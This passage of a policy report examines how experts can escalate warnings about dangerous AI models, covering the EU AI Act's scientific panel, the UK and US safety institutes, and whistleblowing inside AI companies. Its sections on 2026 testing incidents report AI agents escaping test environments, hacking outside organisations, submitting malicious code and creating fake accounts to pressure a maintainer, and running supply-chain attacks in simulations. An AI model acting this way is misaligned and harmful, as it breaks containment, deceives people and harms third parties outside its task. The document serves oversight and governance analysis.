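There is no clear duty to publish alerts or the AI Office's responses either. The secretariat must publish the "opinions or recommendations" that the panel gives as part of its Article 68 tasks, except where this would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. Alerting the AI Office is one of those tasks, so an alert could arguably count as an opinion. But the regulation elsewhere mentions Article 68 tasks and Article 90 alerts separately, and its list of documents for publication includes neither alerts nor the AI Office's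 responses, so the more natural reading is that both can stay secret.

Secrecy is sensible while an alert describes a weakness that nobody has fixed, but it is harder to defend after the AI Office has closed the case. If the panel sent five alerts and the AI Office closed all five without commenting publicly, outsiders couldn't tell whether the panel was raising false alarms or the AI Office was ignoring good warnings.

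### The panel's first six months

The Commission had meant to use alerts much earlier. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began only a year later. In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models during that year. The Commission believed the AI Office could act on the alerts to assess systemic risks, even with few formal powers.

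The EU had no scientific panel to send alerts for ten of the twelve months that those alerts were supposed to cover. The European Commission accepted applications from 16 June to 14 September 2025 but did not announce the panel's 60 members until 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Until then, the EU had no working procedure for catching dangerous models that its threshold might miss.

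The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for chair and Nicolas Moës for vice-chair. Most members work in academia. The panel includes Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the proposal for a capability score, and Yoshua Bengio of the *International AI Safety Report*.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their stricter duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission was asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

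Two incidents that summer had made the security questions more pressing. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents about what had happened. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

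Five days before that report, the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They discussed models that had escaped human control, the difficulty of monitoring newer models, and the prospect of AI systems improving themselves. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Virkkunen told the experts that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and that one topic was whether companies ran their models in environments the models couldn't break out of.

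According to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report, the experts warned that leading companies were investing in ever more powerful models without adequate cybersecurity and safety practices, that many incidents might be going unreported, and that more capable models tended to drift further from what their designers intended. The first two warnings are about how companies behave, so they would have been difficult to put in an alert about a single model and were better raised in a meeting.

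After the meeting, panel members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, any effect on the EU, and any changes the companies had since made to their risk assessment, safety and security. Uuk describes these as additional requests and reports that the Commission also asked about signs that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

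The question about every breach is a good example of what outside experts can add. If the experts were right that many breaches go unreported, a complete list would be far more useful to a regulator than answers about only the two incidents in the news, provided the companies have noticed every breach.

The panel met in person for the first time at its second regular meeting, on 23 November. The AI Office described its early enforcement work, and members discussed the scope of their first projects on evaluations, cyber risks, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

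### Whether the panel has issued an alert

No qualified alert is public as of early December 2026. The Commission's page about the panel lists none, and its account of the November meeting mentions the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic but no alert. The panel could have sent one in secret, since the rules probably allow that, but this seems unlikely because the panel was still working out the scope of its first projects in late November.

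The panel also had little reason to send an alert about the summer's incidents, because the AI Office already knew about them. The companies had disclosed them, newspapers had covered them, and the AI Office had begun sending requests in August.

The panel's work in October is therefore weak evidence about expert-triggered escalation. It shows that the AI Office will listen to the experts and use their questions when it is already investigating. Escalation would be harder for a model that the AI Office isn't watching, perhaps one from a small company and well below the compute threshold. The experts would have to notice the danger first and then persuade a majority of their colleagues. The panel hasn't publicly faced such a case.

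### Models that escape during testing

The summer's incidents also started a dispute about whether the Act applied to them. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, and the models in both cases were still in testing.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He said its drafters had never envisaged agents escaping from tests, and that it was a stretch to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

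An unnamed Commission official described the exemption more narrowly to Euronews, saying that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face, and Euronews noted that the incident affected customers in the EU.

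Scannell's reading fits the exemption's wording better. The exemption depends on whether the company has put the model on the market, and breaking into another company's computers would not normally count as doing that. The Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose better, because a law about large-scale harm probably isn't meant to exempt testing that harms people who had no part in it.

The AI Office may be able to make its information requests regardless of who is right. OpenAI and Anthropic both have other models on the EU market, and the Act requires them to assess the risks of the most capable ones and keep them secure. The Office can plausibly ask what an escape revealed about a company's risk assessment and security, but it would have a harder time fining the company for the escape itself.

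The dispute matters more for alerts. If Scannell is right, the panel has no clear power to send an alert about a model in testing, even after it has escaped. On the Commission's reading, the panel could send one, but only once the model had affected the EU. Either way, experts who learned during testing that a model was dangerous would have to wait for its release or escape. If the developer let anyone download the model, an alert after release would come too late to prevent copying.

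Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the AI Act may cover models that a company never releases to the public. If so, an alert could concern a model that a company has finished testing and uses for its own research, but not one still being tested.

These cases are becoming more common. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google disclosed a similar incident in September, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

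The panel may not hear about the next incident. Maarten Herbosch, a panel member, concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Act's duty to report serious incidents required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that companies may not have to report future ones. Panel members would then have to rely on a company's voluntary disclosure, a government tester or someone inside the company to learn of anything that might warrant an alert.

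## What can AI safety institutes do with what they find?

An AI safety institute can test a model, tell the developer and the rest of its government what it found, and publish the results, but it can't make anyone act on them. This is true of both the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### How an institute works

With a closed model, the work usually goes through four steps:

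1. The institute and the developer agree on access, including which version the institute will test and for how long. An institute can only find what these terms let it look for.
2. The institute runs its tests, often with the developer's safeguards switched off. This measures what the model could do for someone who got around them.
3. It tells the developer the results. The developer can add safeguards, change its own risk rating, delay the release or do nothing.
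4. It may publish some or all of the findings, often after the model is already on sale.

The first step is unnecessary if the developer has published the model's parameters, because the institute can download the model and run it on its own computers.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the institute as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The British government set it up in 2023 without an act of Parliament and said at the time that it was not a regulator. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards and doesn't regulate companies. Under its earlier name, CAISI signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The Commerce Secretary renamed it in June 2025 and told it to make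 voluntary agreements with developers and to assess American and foreign AI systems.

Neither institute can compel companies to do anything. A company can refuse to give them a model, withdraw access during testing or release a model against their advice, without breaking any law that the institutes enforce. Bills in Congress would let the American government block a dangerous model, but none has passed. A finding can still lead other officials to use their own powers, for instance over what software government departments buy.

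### The December 2026 network test

AISI's strongest recent finding concerns OpenAI's Astra models. The institute tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must break into without human help. The designers left a weak route for the model to find in earlier ranges, but not in the new one, Zero Energy. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research and took five months to design, build and secure. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

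AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Model | Runs that compromised the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

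Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence about this particular network. If the model's true success rate were 75%, it would succeed twelve times in a row only about 3% of the time. How far the result applies to other networks is less certain, because several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the result doesn't describe the version that the public can use.
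- The network had automated defences, but no security team was watching it or responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold.

It is harder to tell how other conditions affected the result. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI regards the result as a minimum because the models might have done better with more time or better tools. In the next version of the range, it plans to separate breaking into the network from moving around inside it.

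AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical for cybersecurity. A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI's evidence is about the second criterion. The setup error weakens that evidence somewhat, since the models didn't have to complete the very start of the attack.

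*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, was more cautious about the older of the two models. It found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. The two evaluations are compatible if Irregular's targets were better defended than Zero Energy. They also show how much the Critical rating depends on what counts as "hardened", a word that OpenAI chose and interprets.

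AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and ran its tests between 10 and 13 November, but OpenAI made the decisions that followed. On 17 November, OpenAI published a system card, its safety report on the model, which gave the Critical rating. It launched the model with tighter safeguards and reserved a more permissive version for approved security professionals. OpenAI had already strengthened its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra. When it tested whether GPT-6 Astra could be tricked into giving forbidden cyber help, the model refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one attempt in twelve still succeeded.

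The British government responded with advice. On the day AISI published, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that progress in frontier models changes the risks for every organisation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours. The advice was useful to network defenders, but it placed no duty on OpenAI.

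### Chinese models that nobody submitted

CAISI also tests models whose developers never asked it to. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

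The latest evaluation, done jointly with AISI, covers Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, compares Kimi K3 with other models on ExploitBench, which gives a model a known software flaw and measures how often it can turn the flaw into a complete working attack. This test is narrower than Zero Energy, where the models had to find their own way through a whole network, but it is quicker to run, which suits a preliminary assessment.

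These evaluations are the closest either institute comes to expert-triggered escalation. Government scientists choose a model because they think it matters, regardless of its training compute or whether its developer cooperates. They could also choose a small, efficient model that falls below every legal threshold.

It is much less clear what a government can do afterwards. If the model is closed, the developer may at least add safeguards. If it is open-weight, the developer can't change the copies people have downloaded, and anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall treats the popularity of open-weight models as evidence that safeguards that depend on the developer have limits.

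Users can still stop running a model if somebody warns them. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy, but that much of this use was hard to track. If CAISI found a serious danger in one of these models today, the government would have no list of companies to warn. The committee recommended finding out which models are running and sharing information about threats.

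Other proposals would make such testing routine. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of a major model's release, according to 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a Chinese translation of its report. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, argues that the United States should neither ban advanced Chinese models nor ignore their risks. A 72-hour deadline would be much shorter than the two weeks the EU's AI Office has to decide on an alert, though many people can download a popular model in that time. It would also leave little time for anything except existing tests, so the assessment would probably miss a danger nobody had built a test for.

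### The July 2026 testing incident

Testing a dangerous model can put people at risk. In July 2026, AISI gave several models a hacking exercise that required them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and deliberately left the models connected to the internet, which was its standard practice then. In some runs, models went outside the exercise and acted against real people and organisations.

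AISI's security team noticed unexpected data leaving a test system on 28 July, and the institute then reviewed 122 runs of the exercise. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of the runs, and that AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such action in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%.

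In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer didn't accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI published an incident report on 4 August, a week after noticing the problem, and admitted that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. AISI (2026) says it has since improved its isolation and monitoring of tests and no longer provides internet access as standard in its cyber tests. Anthropic did its own analysis and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI had a reason to blame the model, and Anthropic had a reason to blame the test, so it is reassuring that both admitted fault. But nobody had the authority to order an independent investigation, so AISI and Anthropic decided for themselves what to examine and publish.

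Private testing has had the same problem. The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July happened during exercises built by an outside partner, because a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) adds a fourth, from January 2026. Anthropic missed it in its first search of about 141,000 transcripts and found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) also lists Meta among the companies whose models reached real systems during security tests over the summer. AISI's week from detection to disclosure looks quick by comparison, although its team had the advantage of catching the problem as it happened.

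The incident also gave AISI evidence it hadn't been looking for. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation to find out why the model had attacked. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

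A developer shown a bad result from a simulated test can reply that the model knew the situation wasn't real. That reply is weaker now, because Mythos 5 wrongly assumed that real people were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to believe it is in a simulation.

### Co-operation against force

The main argument for voluntary access is that companies will show an adviser things they would hide from a regulator. OpenAI gave AISI an unreleased model with its cyber safeguards off, days before launch. Company lawyers would be more nervous about giving that access to a body that could use the results to fine the company or block the release. Voluntary access can also be quick. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra four days before OpenAI published its system card, with no formal request, deadline or appeal.

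The EU's experience gives this argument some support. The AI Office has legal powers to demand information, but in October it was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the summer's incidents. The comparison is somewhat unfair because AISI ran its own tests and had its own logs, while the AI Office had to ask for everything.

The counterargument is that a company can hear an institute's findings and proceed anyway. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would launch unsanctioned attacks like those of July, this time entirely in simulation. The model ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*), a higher rate than for two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI released the model anyway, and the public learned of the finding on 28 September, after the release, from AISI's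 *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

The release may have been defensible. AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such activity, so the rate in public use should be lower. But OpenAI alone judged whether the classifiers were good enough, and if AISI had disagreed, it could have done no more than say so.

The December test doesn't settle the argument, because OpenAI and AISI agreed. A case would be harder if an institute considered a model dangerous, the developer disagreed, and a rival was about to launch something similar. Voluntary arrangements are least reliable in that situation, which is also when findings most need some means of enforcement.

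Voluntary access also mainly covers the companies that need escalation least. The developers that work closely with the institutes are mostly large, and their models already attract attention from regulators, journalists and outside researchers. A small company with an unusually capable biology model might never contact an institute, and if it kept the model's parameters private, the institute couldn't test the model fully without the company's help.

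Governments may be able to keep much of companies' co-operation while giving findings more force. The institute could remain an adviser with no power to punish anyone, and a separate authority could be required to respond to its most serious findings. Companies might then share less, knowing that the results could reach that authority. There is weak evidence that they wouldn't stop sharing altogether. OpenAI gave AISI a pre-release model in November, three months after the EU gained powers to enforce its rules against the company, even though EU officials could read anything AISI published.

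### Warnings across borders

Institutes share what they find mainly through joint work. The UK and the US agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and the Kimi K3 assessment recently came out of that agreement. Joint testing means neither country has to build every test itself, and a developer will find it harder to dismiss a result that two governments have signed. In November 2024, the UK, the US, Japan, the EU and others formed an international network of institutes. The network has mostly worked on common testing methods, and membership doesn't oblige an institute to pass on a warning about a dangerous model.

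Intelligence agencies can issue their own warnings. In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an alliance of American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies, warned that AI would fundamentally change cyberattack and defence within months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that five months later, software companies were fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. The warning may have been early, or the fixes may have helped prevent attacks. Either way, the warning was about AI as a whole and didn't identify a particular model for regulators to examine.

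Publication is the most dependable way to share a finding with other countries, but it is slow and leaves out whatever is too dangerous to make public. AISI's public report on Zero Energy appeared two weeks after OpenAI's system card. An institute could send another government a confidential report sooner, if it chose to and its agreement with the developer allowed it.

The EU's scientific panel could make good use of such reports, since the rules don't prevent it from citing a foreign government's tests in an alert. A joint assessment like the one of Kimi K3 could save the panel months of work on a model that the AI Office wasn't watching. The panel can require an authority to decide whether to act, but it has no laboratory and little evidence of its own. AISI spent five months building a single test and has had unreleased models to run it on, but no law requires anyone to respond to its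 findings.

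## Can scientists inside AI companies raise the alarm?

Scientists inside AI companies can raise the alarm, but executives usually decide what happens next, and the law protects only some of those who report a concern outside the company. A developer's staff work with a model from early in its training, so they can notice a dangerous ability months before any regulator or institute has access.

### Routes inside the companies

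Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives scientists two ways to raise the alarm. The first is the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. In-house experts draft it and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. Afterwards they send their decision and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that chooses some of its directors. The report needs approval from the board and the Trust only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk.

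The second route is for reports that Anthropic is breaking its own policy. Staff can report anonymously and choose a recipient other than the Officer. A scientist who believes the model is dangerous even though the company has followed its policy has no breach to report, and has to rely on the first route.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards for each major release and recommends what to do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members for one-year terms and makes the final decision, and can do so without the group. The board can reverse the decision, and one of its committees can review it and require reports from the leadership. Any employee can raise a concern about how the company applies the framework, and OpenAI has had an anonymous hotline since April 2024. Employees can also ask for a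 summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so a scientist can often find out whether the leadership followed it.

The framework dates from April 2025, and the staff behind it may have changed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

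Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves decisions to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it, and describes no route for an individual employee. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) does name a body that approves model releases, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum. The newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's governance section thin. Google may have good internal channels, but outsiders can't judge them from these documents.

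| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can raise a concern | Any member of staff | Any employee | Not stated in the framework |
| Who decides on a release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designated person | Launch Review forum |
| Role of the board | Hears afterwards; must approve in some cases | Can reverse the decision | Some directors of the parent company sit on a council on advanced AI |
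| Who outside hears of a serious concern | The public, if Anthropic chooses | Authorities, where the law requires it | Governments, which Google "aims" to tell about an unmitigated, material risk to public safety |

All three companies have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code requires them to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks, and to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Each company still decides whether to release a model.

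### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, without having established that it had crossed the threshold requiring them, which concerned help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one of Anthropic's trials, people drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic thought this too low to confirm that the model had crossed the threshold but too high to rule it out.

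The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic therefore added classifiers that block dangerous requests about such weapons, and tightened its security against theft of the model's parameters. It did not do this for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released on the same day, because it could still rule out the danger there.

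A false alarm would have done little harm in this case. The classifiers covered a narrow set of topics, so most customers would hardly have noticed them, and Anthropic could have removed them later.

Anthropic also controlled the standard it had to meet. Eight days before the launch, it amended the policy so that the stricter security level no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision. The change may have been sensible, but an outside regulator would have been less likely to make it so close to the launch.

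### How later frameworks treat doubt

OpenAI did something similar with Astra in 2026, at a much higher level of capability. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 7 August, describes the steps the company was taking because it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that confirmation, work on the model would have continued under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

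OpenAI also applied the principle to day-to-day monitoring. Its systems page the safety, security and research teams when they flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary. According to OpenAI, those teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. This is a strong form of escalation because the staff on call don't have to prove a danger or persuade an executive first. However, it applies to what a model does during training and testing, not to a scientist's broader worry about what the model could do after release.

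OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the California and EU rules, says that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. This describes past practice but doesn't commit the company to doing the same in the future.

Google allows for uncertainty by setting "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels. A model that reaches one gets a closer assessment and a response plan. If the assessment finds that the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may simply be to move the alert threshold. Google also defines one of its lower levels by uncertainty. A model reaches that level when it is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control.

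Anthropic has moved partly in the other direction. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The current policy keeps the 2025 protections for weapons risks, but it presents the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't promise to follow alone. It requires outside review of a Risk Report only when Anthropic *concludes* that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Under that wording, no review is required if Anthropic merely can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold.

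There are partial remedies. The Trust can demand an outside review at any time, and at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, so many people could notice a misleading public version. Anthropic also doesn't wait for a model to cross the threshold before publishing a risk report. In February 2026, it published one on Claude Opus 4.6, which it had determined did not cross the threshold. Doubt about whether a model has crossed the threshold now leads more reliably to disclosure than to new safeguards.

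### Protection in California

California's SB 53 protects staff who report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer may not punish a protected disclosure or use a contract, such as a secrecy agreement, to prevent one.

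Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports with their officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director accused in a report.

The act leaves out many people who might see a danger:

- It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across a problem while doing other work may not qualify.
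- It doesn't cover contractors or outside testers, although developers rely on both to probe their models.
- It doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, foreign regulators or independent scientists. An employee in San Francisco who wrote to the EU's AI Office would need some other law.
- It applies only to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations.

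The last limit is the most serious for expert-triggered escalation. SB 53 doesn't protect a scientist at a small company with an unusually dangerous biology model, because its whistleblower protections depend on the same threshold that the model falls below. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but it mainly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, and a company whose model is below the threshold may not be breaking any law.

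### Duties to report incidents

Developers also have their own duty to report incidents, whether or not an employee raises the alarm. California usually gives them 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code of practice allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

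These duties mostly begin when something has gone wrong, so a test result is not an incident, however worrying it is. California makes one useful exception. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, the developer must report it even if nobody has been hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

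### Protection in the EU

The AI Office opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people "professionally connected" to a provider can anonymously report suspected violations, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. That wording seems broad enough to cover contractors and paid testers. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate complaints channel, but they must identify themselves.

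For the first eight months, the Commission's whistleblower tool gave its users little protection beyond confidentiality. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that the EU Whistleblower Directive, which bans retaliation, began to cover reports about the AI Act only on 2 August 2026. The directive protects employees, contractors, former staff and people working for suppliers. It does not cover academics who test a model but have no working relationship with its developer, though the developer cannot fire them.

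The directive protects employees who report breaches of the law, but the provider of a dangerous model below the compute threshold may have no systemic-risk duties to breach. The AI Office could still use an employee's report to designate the model, but the employee would be less sure of protection. The directive also works through the national laws of EU countries, while most scientists at the leading companies work in California or London. An American employer could dismiss someone in San Francisco for reporting to the AI Office, and a European court might be able to do little about it.

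The process is also slow. The AI Office has up to three months to give feedback to a whistleblower, or six in exceptional cases, compared with two weeks to decide on an alert from the scientific panel.

### The proposed federal law

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill several of the gaps in American law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with supporters from both parties. It would protect independent contractors as well as employees, and cover failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even when nobody had broken a law. It doesn't depend on training compute, so it would apply to small companies that SB 53 misses.

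There is no public sign that either chamber has passed the bill, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027. Industry opposition may be one obstacle. According to The Information, developers including OpenAI and Anthropic have opposed laws that protect whistleblowers, arguing that trade secrets might leak. That worry is reasonable when employees go to the press, but it is a weak reason to oppose protections for confidential reports to a regulator.

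### Evidence of use

The best-documented cases concern the freedom to speak rather than a particular model. Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned. It dropped the requirement after the terms became public. A few weeks later, current and former staff of leading AI companies published an open letter on the "right to warn". TechRepublic reported that they asked for an end to such agreements and an anonymous way to take concerns to companies, regulators or independent organisations.

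That July, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's secrecy agreements (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). In August, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to the company about the same agreements (Grassley, 2024). In October, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI, which campaigns for better protection of AI insiders. The publication followed months of criticism, so outside pressure probably helped.

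There is no public case of an insider using SB 53 or the EU tool to report a dangerous model to an authority. Both are new, and successful reports may stay confidential, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised figures on reports, which should make it easier to tell. Low numbers could still have several explanations, one being that employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' policies. AIWI says it has evidence that this is true of many AI employees.

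### Better knowledge, less independence

Insiders could raise the alarm while a model is still in testing, when the scientific panel may have no power to send an alert. They can see training results, failed tests and near misses as they happen, and they know which tests the company chose not to run.

Scientists inside AI companies risk more by raising the alarm than outside experts do. They may lose their salary, unvested shares and perhaps the right to stay in the country, while an outside expert usually risks little. Secure public employment doesn't fully remove this pressure. At the US Food and Drug Administration, managers pressed a drug safety reviewer to soften a finding. A company can also reorganise the team, replace the committee or rewrite the threshold.

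The Claude Opus 4 and Astra cases are good evidence that companies can act on their scientists' doubts. In both, the leadership accepted the doubts and announced the response itself. Neither shows what happens when scientists think a model is too dangerous to release and the chief executive disagrees. Under all three frameworks, the scientists' next step inside the company would be to appeal to people the company has chosen.

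An employee who used the EU's reporting tool would reach the AI Office, not the scientific panel. The published rules don't require the Office to share such reports with the panel, so the panel might never see the evidence it would need to issue an alert.

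## What did review boards for dangerous pathogen research catch and miss?

American review boards changed or stopped a few risky experiments, but the projects that caused the most alarm reached a board only after the work was finished, or not at all. The disputes are about gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus or other microbe a new or stronger ability, such as spreading through the air, often to learn which natural mutations to watch for. Since 2012, the US government has used both lists of microbes, which work much like fixed thresholds for AI, and expert judgement to identify projects that need special review.

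In dangerous pathogen research, a miss is a project that deserved a review and didn't get one, whether or not it caused harm. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the literature for *High Risk Research* (2026) and found no source that identified an outbreak as definitely resulting from such research. But one of the eight experts it interviewed was convinced that COVID-19 had resulted from it.

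### The bird flu papers

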